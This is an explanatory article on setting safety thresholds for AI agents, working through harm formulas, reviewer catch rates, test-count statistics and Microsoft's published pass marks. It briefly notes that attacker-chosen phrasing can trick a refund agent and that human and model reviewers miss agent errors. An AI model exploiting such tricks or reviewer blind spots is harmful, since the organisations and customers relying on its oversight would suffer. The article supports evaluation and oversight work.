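# Setting Safety Thresholds for AI Agents by Role Risk and Organisational Baseline

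## How a pass mark follows from the harm an organisation can accept

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, changing records or paying out money, rather than only answering questions. An organisation that tests an agent before putting it to work measures how often the agent breaks company policy, takes a wrong action, or keeps a case that it should have passed to a person. Each of these rates is a safety metric. A threshold is the value of a metric that the agent must meet before the organisation deploys it or gives it more freedom. A pass mark is a threshold stated as a pass rate, so a limit of 2% policy violations is a pass mark of 98%.

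*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own steps and use of tools. Both definitions imply that an agent's mistake can take effect without a person carrying it out, which matters more for setting thresholds than the difference between them.

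Regulators mostly don't set a pass mark. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) reviews the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. All of them call for evaluation, but none sets a general pass mark. The paper also separates two tasks that people often confuse. In risk assessment, an organisation decides which harms it will accept, and in evaluation, it tests whether the system stays within those limits. A threshold turns the decision about harm into a number that a test can check.

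That decision depends on role risk, which is the harm an agent can do in its job. Role risk reflects how severe a failure would be, how many tasks the agent handles, whether anyone can reverse the damage, and how likely someone is to catch the error first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says a higher failure rate may be fine where the potential harm is minor. Some companies publish different pass marks for different roles, as Microsoft does for four kinds of agent. The more basic question is how to derive such a number.

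### Where the threshold sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear, defence and automotive engineers have relied on safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). The classic definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), limits the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise ties its definition to a particular training or deployment context, so a safety case cannot cover an agent in general.

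Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Take an agent that pays refunds:

- The claim is that it will cause no more than $10,000 of wrongful refunds a year.
- The argument is that, at the expected volume and cost per error, yearly losses stay under $10,000 as long as the agent errs on fewer than 0.1% of refunds.
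- The evidence is a set of test results.
- The assumptions about use are that real requests resemble the test requests, that volume stays near the forecast, and that the agent has no power to do anything except pay refunds.

The 0.1% threshold is the part of the argument that connects the test results to the claim, but it does so only while the assumptions hold. If the company doubles the agent's workload, the agent can still pass at 0.1% even though the claim is no longer true.

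Many thresholds are not tied to the harm an organisation can accept. Lee and colleagues illustrate a threshold argument with a system whose estimated risk score of 0.18 falls below its organisation's limit of 0.25. The form of the argument is fine, but the example leaves open why the limit is 0.25 and what harm people would face at 0.26. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) build a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. Their top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm stays under 1 in 10,000 over three months. This claim is better formed because it specifies a probability, an outcome and an expiry date, each of which a critic can challenge.

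### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

The expected harm from an agent over a year is a product of four terms:

*yearly harm = tasks per year × failure rate × chance that nobody catches the failure × cost per uncaught failure*

Fix the harm that the organisation will tolerate, and the highest acceptable failure rate follows:

*highest acceptable failure rate = tolerable yearly harm ÷ (tasks per year × chance that nobody catches the failure × cost per uncaught failure)*

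This limit is the absolute cap. It depends on tolerable harm alone and takes no account of how well anyone else does the job.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive the same product for a single decision. Expected loss equals the probability of harm times the average loss when harm occurs. If harm arises only from failures that get through, the probability of harm is the probability of a failure times the probability that the failure gets through. The derivation also assumes that the failure rate does not depend on how much of the work runs without people. They present this as theory and leave empirical testing to others.

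Their worked example is a lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month with an AI system that fails on 3% of them, where each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85% of failures go through and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With reviewers who catch 85% of failures, it is $225,000. Solving the same formula for the failure rate shows that a lender that would tolerate a loss of $225,000 a month but wanted to drop the reviewers would need a rate of about 0.53%, between five and six times lower than its current rate.

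An organisation has to set its tolerable loss before it sees the test results. A team that already knows its agent fails 0.3% of the time can always choose a tolerable loss that makes 0.3% acceptable. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with operational resilience, argues that a firm should define in advance "how bad is too bad", for wrong outputs as well as for outages.

Two roles can need very different pass marks. Suppose two agents each handle 100,000 tasks a year, and the organisation will tolerate $10,000 of loss from each. One drafts messages for a reviewer who catches 95% of its errors. The other pays refunds that nobody checks.

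| | Drafting assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Tolerable yearly loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance that nobody catches a failure | 5% | 100% |
| Cost per uncaught failure | $20 | $100 |
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Failures per year at that rate | 10,000 | 100 |
| Failures that do harm | 500 | 100 |

The two caps differ by a factor of 100, which is the factor of 20 from the reviewer multiplied by the factor of 5 from the cost of an error. With a single pass mark of, say, 98%, drafting assistants that are good enough would fail, and refund agents that lose $200,000 a year would pass.

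Refund errors are a realistic concern. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, partly on simulated customer-service work, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. They also observe that an agent with 90% success may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system, which roughly matches the result of the arithmetic.

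Under the harm formula, the permitted failure rate falls as volume rises. If the refund agent's workload doubles, its cap halves to 0.05%. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) instead proposes fixed "failure budgets" by risk class. It rightly holds that a credit-decision system and an internal search tool should have different limits even when they run on the same model. For the most critical class, it allows one failure per 1,000 requests, after weighting failures by severity. But a fixed rate lets total harm grow with use, because a system handling a million requests is allowed a thousand times as many failures as one handling a thousand.

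### How much a reviewer can carry

The drafting assistant's limit is as high as 10% because of the reviewer's 95% catch rate. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the limit drops to 2.5%, and with no reviewer it is 0.5%. The catch rate loosens the threshold more than any other figure, but it describes the reviewer rather than the agent, and organisations seldom have good grounds for it.

People who check agents' work can be confident in their checks and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes gave correct output, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, or saw evidence of it and misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026)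 reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, in which people also missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A reviewer's own estimate of how many errors they catch is therefore poor evidence for the formula. Planting known errors in the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches would give better evidence.

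The share of defects a reviewer catches also depends on how much checking the reviewer does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates this effect, though its reviewer was an AI model checking AI-written financial briefs, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer caught none of the planted defects with no lookups into the underlying accounts, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. A drafting assistant whose reviewer catches 48% has a cap of just under 1%.

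The same reviewer also checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were common. If human reviewers behave that way, they may catch a smaller share of errors as the agent's error rate falls. Suppose the drafting assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but its reviewer becomes less careful and catches 90% of errors instead of 95%. The yearly loss stays at $10,000, so the upgrade hasn't reduced the harm. An organisation that recalculates a threshold after an upgrade should therefore measure the catch rate again.

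Review also costs money, which the harm formula doesn't include. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review on 39.2% of tasks and the other on 29.6%. At 100,000 tasks a year, that gap would mean 9,600 extra reviews.

### How many clean tests each role needs

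If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the "rule of three" gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. An agent that fails each test with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing them all. That chance is 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least one test more than 95% of the time.

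Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their own series of operations, and restricted it to samples above 30. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact version to automated control systems at a looser confidence level of 90%, where 45 runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%.

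About 30 tests without a failure are enough for the drafting assistant. The refund agent needs about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 2,995. Smaller samples can mislead, because a system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all 520 tests in a 520-test sample, by Kaur's calculation.

An agent that meets its cap can also fail the test. A refund agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half of what the cap allows, has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. After one failure, the organisation would need roughly 4,700 tests in total, with no further failure, to support the same cap. It therefore needs either an agent far better than the cap requires or a much longer test. It should also know how to handle an inconclusive result. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after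 each change, allows verdicts of pass, fail and inconclusive. In its worked example, 50 trials against a threshold of 85% give a confidence interval that extends down to 78.9%. The verdict is inconclusive, which is not enough evidence to deploy the agent.

This arithmetic assumes that tests are independent, but they rarely are, because developers write a modest number of templates and vary the wording. Kaur gives the standard correction. With 25 variants per template and a mild correlation of 0.1 among them, each test provides only about 29% as much information as an independent one. As a rough guide, this reduces the refund agent's 3,000 tests to the equivalent of about 880 independent ones, which support only an upper bound of 0.34% on its failure rate, more than three times the cap.

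A clean test result also doesn't carry over to real use by itself. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That gap is unsurprising, because the sets are meant to resemble attacks and not ordinary traffic. But without an assumption that links test cases to real cases, no clean test can put a limit on failures in deployment. The tests may also miss failures that occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked whenever they report zero adverse effects. If the program that grades the refund tests checks only that a refund went out, and not that the customer was owed one, 3,000 clean tests are little evidence that the agent issues refunds correctly.

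### Adding the baseline

A baseline is the measured performance of whatever the agent is compared with, which may be the staff who do the job now, an older system, or an earlier version of the same agent. A relative threshold sets the limit by comparison with that baseline, as in "no worse than current staff". Because two measured rates rarely match exactly, the threshold needs a margin, which is how far the agent may fall short of the baseline and still count as no worse. The two rates also need to come from a comparable case mix, meaning a similar blend of easy, hard, common and rare tasks. An agent that handles simple refunds and leaves disputes to staff can look better than the staff even if it would do worse on the same cases. Measuring a baseline well takes substantial work.

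A relative threshold works even where nobody can quantify the harm or say what a correct answer is. Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier bids. A bid has no true score, only the scores that people gave before, so the strongest possible claim in the safety case was that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

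A relative threshold is only as strict as its baseline. The refund agent's absolute cap is 0.1%, or 100 errors a year. If refund staff err on 0.4% of cases, they make 400 errors a year, which cost the organisation $40,000. An agent required only to be "no worse than staff" could do the same, causing four times the harm that the organisation called tolerable. But if staff err on only 0.02% of cases, or 20 a year, the absolute cap alone would allow an agent that makes five times as many errors as they do.

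The case for applying the stricter of the two limits is that each is too lax in some cases where the other is not. If staff err on 0.4% of refunds, the agent must meet the 0.1% cap; if they err on 0.02%, it must meet 0.02%, plus any margin. The cap is easy to defend, because harm does not become tolerable just because staff already cause it. Holding the agent to a staff error rate below the cap is harder to defend. If an agent that errs on 0.05% of refunds adds $3,000 of errors a year and saves far more in wages, there may be no good reason to refuse it. But the cap is the most harm the organisation can accept, not an amount it is entitled to cause, and the customers who suffer the extra errors do not receive the savings. If the trade is worth making, the organisation can set a wider margin, record its reasons, and make someone accountable for the decision. Under the cap alone, the error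 rate could rise fivefold, from 0.02% to 0.1%, without anyone deciding to allow it.

A stricter pass mark requires more tests. Supporting a failure rate below 0.02% takes about 15,000 tests with no failures, compared with 3,000 for the cap. Comparing two systems' measured rates takes more tests than bounding one system's rate. Kaur finds that 299 tests with no failures are enough to bound one system's failure rate at 1%, whereas an 80% chance of detecting that a second system has halved that rate requires about 3,700 tests of each system.

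### When the rule protects a worse process

The stricter rule can keep a bad human process in place even when an agent would do better. If staff err on 0.4% of refunds and the agent on 0.2%, the agent would cut the yearly loss from $40,000 to $20,000. But the agent's error rate is above the 0.1% cap, so staff keep handling refunds and the organisation loses an extra $20,000 a year. This situation is probably common. Lee and colleagues note that many incumbent processes, including human ones, were never rigorously validated. An organisation that measures its staff's error rate for the first time may well find it above the cap.

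Cautious statistics can make the problem worse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the chance of events not yet seen, warns that upper bounds can backfire when used in a later decision. After 300 clean tests, an organisation can rule out failure rates above 1%. If it enters 1% in the harm formula as the agent's actual rate, it gets an estimated harm of $100,000 a year and keeps the staff who cost it $40,000, even though nothing in the tests suggests that the agent fails that often. The bound is useful for judging whether the tests have shown the agent to be safe enough, but comparing the agent with the staff requires a best estimate of its failure rate.

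The most convincing reply to the objection is that the agent may start because it performs better than the staff, provided that people review its refunds and its permission expires on a fixed date. In the example, reviewers who catch half of its errors reduce the expected loss to $10,000, exactly the tolerable figure. The reviews also measure the failure rate on real refunds, which the tests could not do, and the organisation can use that rate to decide whether to extend, tighten or end the arrangement. Barrett and colleagues' three-month claim also has the advantage of expiring.

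Temporary permissions tend to become permanent, and the baseline can move in the meantime. If each renewal compares the agent only with its own last quarter, a series of small declines can pass because each comparison uses a newer and worse reference point. This gradual loosening of the standard is called baseline drift. Keeping the original staff baseline and the absolute cap in every renewal guards against it. The objection also points to a problem that exists with or without an agent. If staff have caused $40,000 of harm a year for years and nobody acted, then either $10,000 was never really the limit or the human process needs repair.

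### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses average error rates, so it doesn't distinguish scattered failures from failures that happen together. A refund agent that makes 100 scattered errors a year meets its cap. So does one that works perfectly for ten years except for a single fault, lasting under four days, in which it gets every refund wrong. Both average 100 errors a year, but the second loses $100,000 in those few days, and 3,000 tests run while it was working properly would not reveal the fault. Srivastava and Sah cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which on 1 August 2012 installed software with a configuration error that activated dormant code. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They infer from the size of the loss that the failure had a probability of about 98%, which seems to be more than the formula can support, because a single occurrence is very weak evidence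 of how likely an event was. The case better supports other kinds of limits, such as a maximum payout per hour and a switch that stops the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a respectable average. Older fields set separate targets for the worst outcomes. US aviation, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such an error. For harms this severe, the safety case therefore has to rest on something besides test counts, such as a design that makes the harmful action impossible.

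The formula also fails when someone attacks the agent, because a failure rate describes an agent facing a certain mix of requests, and an attacker chooses the requests. A phrasing that tricks the refund agent might turn up once in a million ordinary conversations, then thousands of times a day after someone posts it online. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their measurements, and tests with attackers are hard to convert into a rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results in developers' published reports. One figure came from repeated runs of a single task, another counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and a third used between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used as *n* in the 3/*n* rule. Kaur similarly argues that when an expert sends a hundred probes,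 each shaped by the last reply, they count as one trial.

Some harms have no agreed price. Srivastava and Sah allow severity to mean dollars, injuries to patients or violations of civil liberties, and concede that comparing across fields would need a common scale, which does not exist. An organisation can still set a cap in the harm's own units. If it will accept at most one leak of a customer's personal data in 100,000 tasks, the limit is 0.001%, and by the rule of three it needs about 300,000 tests without a leak to show that an agent meets it. This avoids inventing a price for privacy, but few test budgets could cover that many tests.

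Even in dollars, the cost of an error depends on whose losses are counted. Wrongly sending a $100 refund costs the company $100, while wrongly refusing one costs the customer $100 and the company nothing at first. A formula based on the company's accounts would therefore count the wrongful refusal as a saving.

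## Microsoft's pass marks for four kinds of agent

Microsoft publishes pass marks for four kinds of agent in its guidance for Copilot Studio, a product that companies use to build their own agents. A team runs its agent on several evaluation sets, each a group of test cases covering one area, and compares the share of cases passed in each set with the threshold for that area. Microsoft tells teams to vary the thresholds by agent, setting them higher if a failure would have worse consequences, people use the agent more often, no one can step in quickly when it fails, or it serves outside customers or a regulated industry.

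| Kind of agent | Description | Safety and compliance | Core business | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk internal tool | Staff only, low stakes, a person reviews every output | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| Medium-risk customer-facing agent | Outside users, some automation, recoverable errors | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| High-risk regulated or financial agent | Outside users, consequential decisions, exposure to regulators | 98% | 92% | 85% |
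| Safety-critical agent | Advises people on health, law or money, with little human supervision | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Microsoft's factors fit the harm formula fairly well. Consequence is the cost per failure, frequency is the number of tasks, and a human fallback lowers the chance that a failure goes uncaught. Audience has no term of its own, though a mistake that reaches a customer or a regulator usually costs more. But none of the table's four descriptions includes frequency, so an agent that handles a thousand requests a year starts from the same pass mark as one that handles a million.

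The marks are also close together. The permitted rate of safety failures falls from 10% for the internal tool to 1% for the safety-critical agent, a factor of ten. The caps for the drafting assistant and the refund agent differed by a factor of 100, and the refund agent's cap of 0.1% equals a pass mark of 99.9%, higher than any in the table. This gap isn't an error, because Microsoft calls its figures "sample starting points, not universal standards" and tells teams to adjust them. But the four factors give only the direction of an adjustment, not its size. A team that starts from 98% and knows its agent is unusually busy can't work out from the guidance whether it needs 98.5% or 99.9%.

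A team also has to decide which column a failure belongs in. If a financial agent pays a refund that the customer was not owed, the team could count it as a core-business error, where the pass mark is 92%, or as a breach of refund policy, where it is 98%. Over 100,000 refunds, the first pass mark would allow up to 8,000 wrong payments and the second up to 2,000.

### From scores to a release decision

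For a customer-facing support agent, Microsoft adds blocking thresholds, which are scores below which the agent must not ship.

| What the tests measure | Starting threshold | Blocking threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and personal data; compliance and required wording | 95–100% | 95% |
| Factual accuracy; grounding in source material; routing of conversations | 85–95% | 80% |
| Use of tools; escalation to a person | 90–95% | 85% |
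| Tone and response quality | 80–90% | 75% |

Most blocking thresholds are five points below the bottom of the starting range, so a team can still release an agent that falls slightly short. The safety and compliance thresholds don't allow this. Microsoft justifies the safety threshold by saying that "any safety failure is high-risk". A threshold of 95% doesn't fit that reason, because an agent can fail one safety test in 20 and still be released. If any failure is high-risk, someone should investigate each one, whatever the overall score.

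Microsoft lets a team set lower thresholds where a human backup exists, but the backup helps only if the agent hands the case over. An agent that meets the 85% escalation mark can still fail to hand over up to 15% of the cases that staff should receive. A team that accepts lower accuracy because it has human backup should first measure how reliably the agent escalates those cases.

The scores lead to one of four outcomes:

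- Block: failures in safety, compliance or critical business functions prevent release.
- Iterate: the agent is promising but needs specific improvements.
- Conditional deployment: the team releases the agent with known limitations, which it documents and monitors.
- Deploy: the agent meets its thresholds on every required evaluation set.

Microsoft describes conditional deployment as a legitimate outcome, and it often makes sense. An agent that handles simple refunds well and disputes badly could start with simple refunds. Writing down that limitation protects people only if the software also stops the agent from taking disputes.

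Microsoft also offers a one-page version of the guidance, which leaves out the four kinds of agent. It has teams block the release of any agent that scores below 95% on safety, and keep improving any agent that scores below 80% on core business. A safety-critical agent that scores 96% on safety would therefore not be blocked, although the full table requires 99%. An internal tool that scores 92% would be blocked, although the full table requires only 90%. Microsoft does tell teams there to compare scores with their own thresholds, but a team in a hurry will probably use the printed numbers.

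### Why small test sets blur the marks

The safety marks are less precise than they look because a test set contains a whole number of cases. The table below gives the most failures an agent can have in a single run and still pass, followed by how many failures the same rate would produce over 100,000 tasks.

| Safety pass mark | 30 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases | 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
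| 90% | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 5,000 |
| 98% | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1,000 |

On 30 cases, one failure gives a score of 96.7%, which is below both 98% and 99%, so a financial agent and a safety-critical health adviser must both pass every case. On 50 cases, the 98% standard allows one failure and the 99% standard allows none.

Passing every case in such a small set is also weak evidence. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 21% chance of passing all 30 cases and so meeting the pass mark for a safety-critical agent. By the rule of three, 30 passes with no failures show only, with about 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than 10%, the rate Microsoft allows for a low-risk internal tool.

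The last column of the table assumes that the agent fails as often in use as it does in testing. A 95% safety mark would then allow 5,000 safety failures in 100,000 tasks. The real number could be much lower, because teams fill safety test sets with requests designed to cause trouble. If only 1% of real requests are like that, and the agent handles all the others safely, an agent that scored 95% would fail 50 times.

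The number could also be higher, especially if the team has used the test cases to repair the agent. Jackson and Khan, writing for the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, warn that after such repairs the tests measure memorisation instead of general ability. This can easily happen with Microsoft's process, in which the team examines each failed case, looks for a setting to change, and runs the set again. If the score rises from 88% to 96% this way, the team has good evidence that it fixed those cases but much weaker evidence about requests it never tested. It can keep the old cases to check that the faults haven't returned, but it needs new ones to estimate the failure rate.

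A test case may also cover only part of a task. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of methods for making agents safe and secure, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) separate rule violations per step from harm per episode (a complete piece of work). If an agent breaks a rule on 1% of its steps, and the steps are independent, it will break at least one rule in nearly 10% of ten-step tasks. A 99% score on single steps therefore corresponds to about 90% on whole tasks of that length.

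### Changing the tests or the threshold

Agents' answers vary between runs, and so do the grades from the language models that often assess them. Microsoft tells teams to run the full evaluation set at least three times and use the average as the baseline. Here "baseline" means the agent's own earlier performance, not staff performance. Microsoft considers variation of up to 5% between runs normal for language-model graders, and advises teams to check the grader if the variation exceeds 10%.

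That variation is large compared with the differences between the safety marks. An agent could score 95%, 97% and 99% on three runs and count as consistent, even though the lowest score only just meets the customer-facing standard and the highest meets the safety-critical one. For sets of 50 cases or more, Microsoft treats a change of 5% or more as meaningful, which is larger than the four-point gap between 95% and 99%.

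Averaging can also hide an intermittent failure. Suppose an agent leaks personal data in one of 50 cases, on one run of three. It passes 149 of 150 attempts, or 99.3%, and meets the safety-critical mark, although the run with the leak scored only 98%. Microsoft tells teams to investigate any case that passes only two of three runs, and for a leak that instruction matters more than the average. Repeating the same cases also doesn't show how the agent handles different wording. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* recommends varying the inputs, for example by renaming data fields or injecting faults, and retesting at regular intervals to detect any decline that would otherwise go unnoticed.

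A team can also raise its score by deleting failed cases instead of improving the agent. An agent that fails four of 50 cases scores 92%. Deleting three of the failed cases raises its score to 97.9% (46 out of 47). Microsoft does not consider a team's work finished if scores improved only because someone removed difficult cases.

Lowering the threshold has the same effect, and Microsoft is less strict about it. A team may stop iterating when every evaluation set is above its threshold, "including the thresholds you adjusted". On a charitable reading, this refers to thresholds that the team fitted to its own risks before testing, as Microsoft recommends. But the wording also covers a team that lowered its safety threshold from 95% to 92% after its agent scored 93%. Microsoft requires the team to understand its remaining failures and to give each known gap an owner and a timeline, but these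 rules don't require the team to explain why it changed the threshold.

To adjust a pass mark safely, the team needs to record the old and new values, the date, and the scores it had already seen, so that anyone can check whether the result came before the new standard. It also needs to record a reason that would hold whatever the agent had scored, such as a lower volume of work or a new reviewer. Lowering the pass mark from 95% to 92% allows 3,000 more failures in 100,000 tasks, raising the total from 5,000 to 8,000. If the reason is a new reviewer where there was none before, that person must catch at least 3,000 of the 8,000 failures, or 37.5%, to keep the harm at its previous level. The team should record the reviewer's measured catch rate rather than the rate it expects.

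A named person also has to accept the risk, preferably someone whose bonus or deadline doesn't depend on the release. The adjustment should expire on a set date, and the team should keep reporting the score against the original threshold so that a series of small changes stays visible. Qi and colleagues recommend that evaluation reports include the release thresholds, the test suite definition, and the versions of the model, prompts and tools, which would cover much of the technical part of this record. The team would need to add the reason for a change and the name of the person who approved it.

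### Caps on severe events

Qi and colleagues set release standards in a different order. A team first caps catastrophic events and violations of hard rules, and sets a minimum for how much of the agent's activity its logs must capture. It then tries to improve the success rate, speed and cost within those limits. As a rule of thumb, they report that many teams in safety-critical settings tolerate catastrophic events only in fewer than 0.1% of runs on high-risk scenarios, and tolerate almost no violations of hard rules such as permission limits.

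The agent then has to pass three gates:

- Replay: the team reruns known incidents and examples of correct behaviour. The agent must not do worse on any top-priority scenario or break any rule in the policy tests.
- Stress test: the agent works in a simulation or sealed-off environment, on unusual cases and under attack. Catastrophic events and successful attacks must stay below set limits, and the agent must not leak anything highly sensitive.
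- Limited live use: the agent sees real requests but can't act on them, or serves a small share of users. A spike in violations or refusals counts against it, and a violation triggers an automatic return to the previous version.

This scheme addresses several weaknesses of a single pass rate. Replay suits test cases that the team has already used for repairs, because it checks that old faults stay fixed. Limited live use shows how the agent handles real requests. Qi and colleagues also insist that teams report stress tests separately from ordinary ones. An agent that passes all 900 ordinary cases but fails 20 of 100 stress cases has a combined score of 98%, enough for Microsoft's high-risk tier.

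Qi and colleagues don't derive the 0.1% figure from the harm an organisation can accept, which is also a weakness of Microsoft's percentages. The rate of catastrophic events in real use also depends on how common the high-risk scenarios are. If one real task in 100 resembles them, a rate of 0.1% comes to one catastrophic event in 100,000 tasks. A company might accept that if the worst outcome is a large mistaken refund, but probably not if the agent can erase a customer's records.

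*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating agents, recommends reporting a severity-weighted rate and a separate count of the most severe events, with zero tolerance for those events. A rate that gives every failure equal weight can hide a rare but severe one. For example, two agents that each fail one safety test in 100 would both score 99%, even if one omitted a standard disclaimer and the other sent a customer's medical file to a stranger.

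Mirto and colleagues also separate deciding whether to stop an action from estimating how often an agent misbehaves. In a hypothetical example, an agent that helps to set up industrial machinery makes 25 recommendations, two of them unsafe. Its measured rate of unsafe recommendations is 8%, but even if the recommendations were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%. Despite this uncertainty, they would immediately block a recommendation that would push a machine outside its safe limits. They would use the rate to decide when the agent needs more supervision or a new round of testing. They present their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

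Zero tolerance for severe failures works badly without a minimum number of tests, because running fewer tests makes a severe failure less likely to show up. An agent that fails severely 1% of the time has a 74% chance of completing 30 tests without a severe failure.

Graders can also raise false alarms. A grader that wrongly reports a severe failure in 1% of cases will produce about three false reports in a 300-case run, even if the agent is perfect. Qi and colleagues recommend fixed software checks for hard rules, such as whether the agent had permission for an action. They would keep language-model graders for softer judgements, partly because a plausible explanation can mislead these graders. A person should still check any reported severe failure before the team dismisses it.

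Pass rates remain useful for qualities such as tone, where one poor answer does little damage. For a customer-facing agent, it is sensible to keep Microsoft's percentages for those qualities, cap serious errors according to how much harm is tolerable, and list in advance the events that stop a release even if they happen only once.

### Companies that release on test results alone

The threshold matters more when nobody checks the agent's work after it passes. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, surveyed companies about whether they let agents change production systems (the live software that a business and its customers use) on automated test results alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents allowed this or were building towards it, compared with 56% in August.

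The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16% worked at companies without autonomous agents, so the 56% is a share of roughly 118 people. Only 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The other 24% were working towards allowing them within a year. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The drop may not reflect a change across companies in general. The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. Final decision-makers on AI purchases also rose from 44% to 53% of the sample. That change alone doesn't explain the drop, because the share among those decision-makers fell too, from 88% to 61%.

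VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) describes an earlier wave covering 157 enterprises, two-thirds of which allowed or were building towards such releases. Reading the three figures as a trend would be risky, because they depend heavily on which companies are counted. For example, the August figure would be 47% instead of 56% if it included companies without autonomous agents.

In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test before release said that at least one agent or language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw within the previous 12 months. In the earlier wave, half reported shipping an agent that passed and then failed a customer. Both figures count respondents who reported at least one case, and a company with 50 agents has many more chances to see one than a company with two, so neither figure is a failure rate for agents.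 Companies have not given up on automated testing despite these failures. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools among respondents rose from 31% to 59% between July and August, while more companies planned to keep a person in charge of the final approval.

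## Thresholds that depend on how much the agent may do alone

Human supervision is one factor among several in Microsoft's four risk profiles. It is central to two other proposals, in which thresholds get stricter as an agent gains freedom to act. One is a general scheme for office work, and the other comes from a mining company. Neither proposal includes results showing that agents cause less harm when they meet its thresholds.

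### Four roles for office agents

In *Agentic Process Automation*, Broda and Miller sort agents by autonomy and criticality. Autonomy is how freely the agent can choose its methods and order its steps. Criticality is how severe the consequences are if it acts wrongly or fails to hand over a case. Rating each as high or low produces four roles.

| Role | Autonomy | Criticality | Example from bank lending | Measures that count most |
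|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Low | Low | Loan processor | Task completion, output quality |
| Assistant | Low | High | Clerk who prepares the file | Output quality, policy compliance, escalation judgment |
| Administrator | High | Low | Underwriter | Reliability, correct use of tools |
| Approver | High | High | Loan officer | Policy compliance, escalation judgment, reliability, correct use of tools |

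The organisation scores every agent from 0 to 5 on the six measures in the table and on efficiency. A 3 means acceptable performance in real use, and a 2 means below standard. The evidence comes from activity logs, automated checks and human review of samples. The organisation then calculates an average using the role's weights, and separately compares the scores with the role's minimums. An agent that scores below the minimum on a protective measure fails for that role, whatever its average. For example, an agent that scores 5 on five measures but 2 on reliability and 2 on use of tools has a simple average of 4.1 but fails as an Administrator.

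### The clinic scheduling agent

Broda and Miller's worked example is an agent in a mid-size medical practice. It books appointments, routes referrals, sends reminders and asks insurers to authorise treatment in advance. A care coordinator reviews exceptions, but the agent handles routine work from start to finish without approval. Broda and Miller class it as an Administrator because it makes no clinical decisions and its errors are "generally recoverable".

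The agent scores 4 on output quality and efficiency, 3 on task completion, and 2 on policy compliance, escalation judgment, tool use, and reliability. Broda and Miller conclude that these scores don't justify the agent's current autonomy. They would limit it to fewer workflows, check the data it enters before each action, and have people review more of its work until the scores improve.

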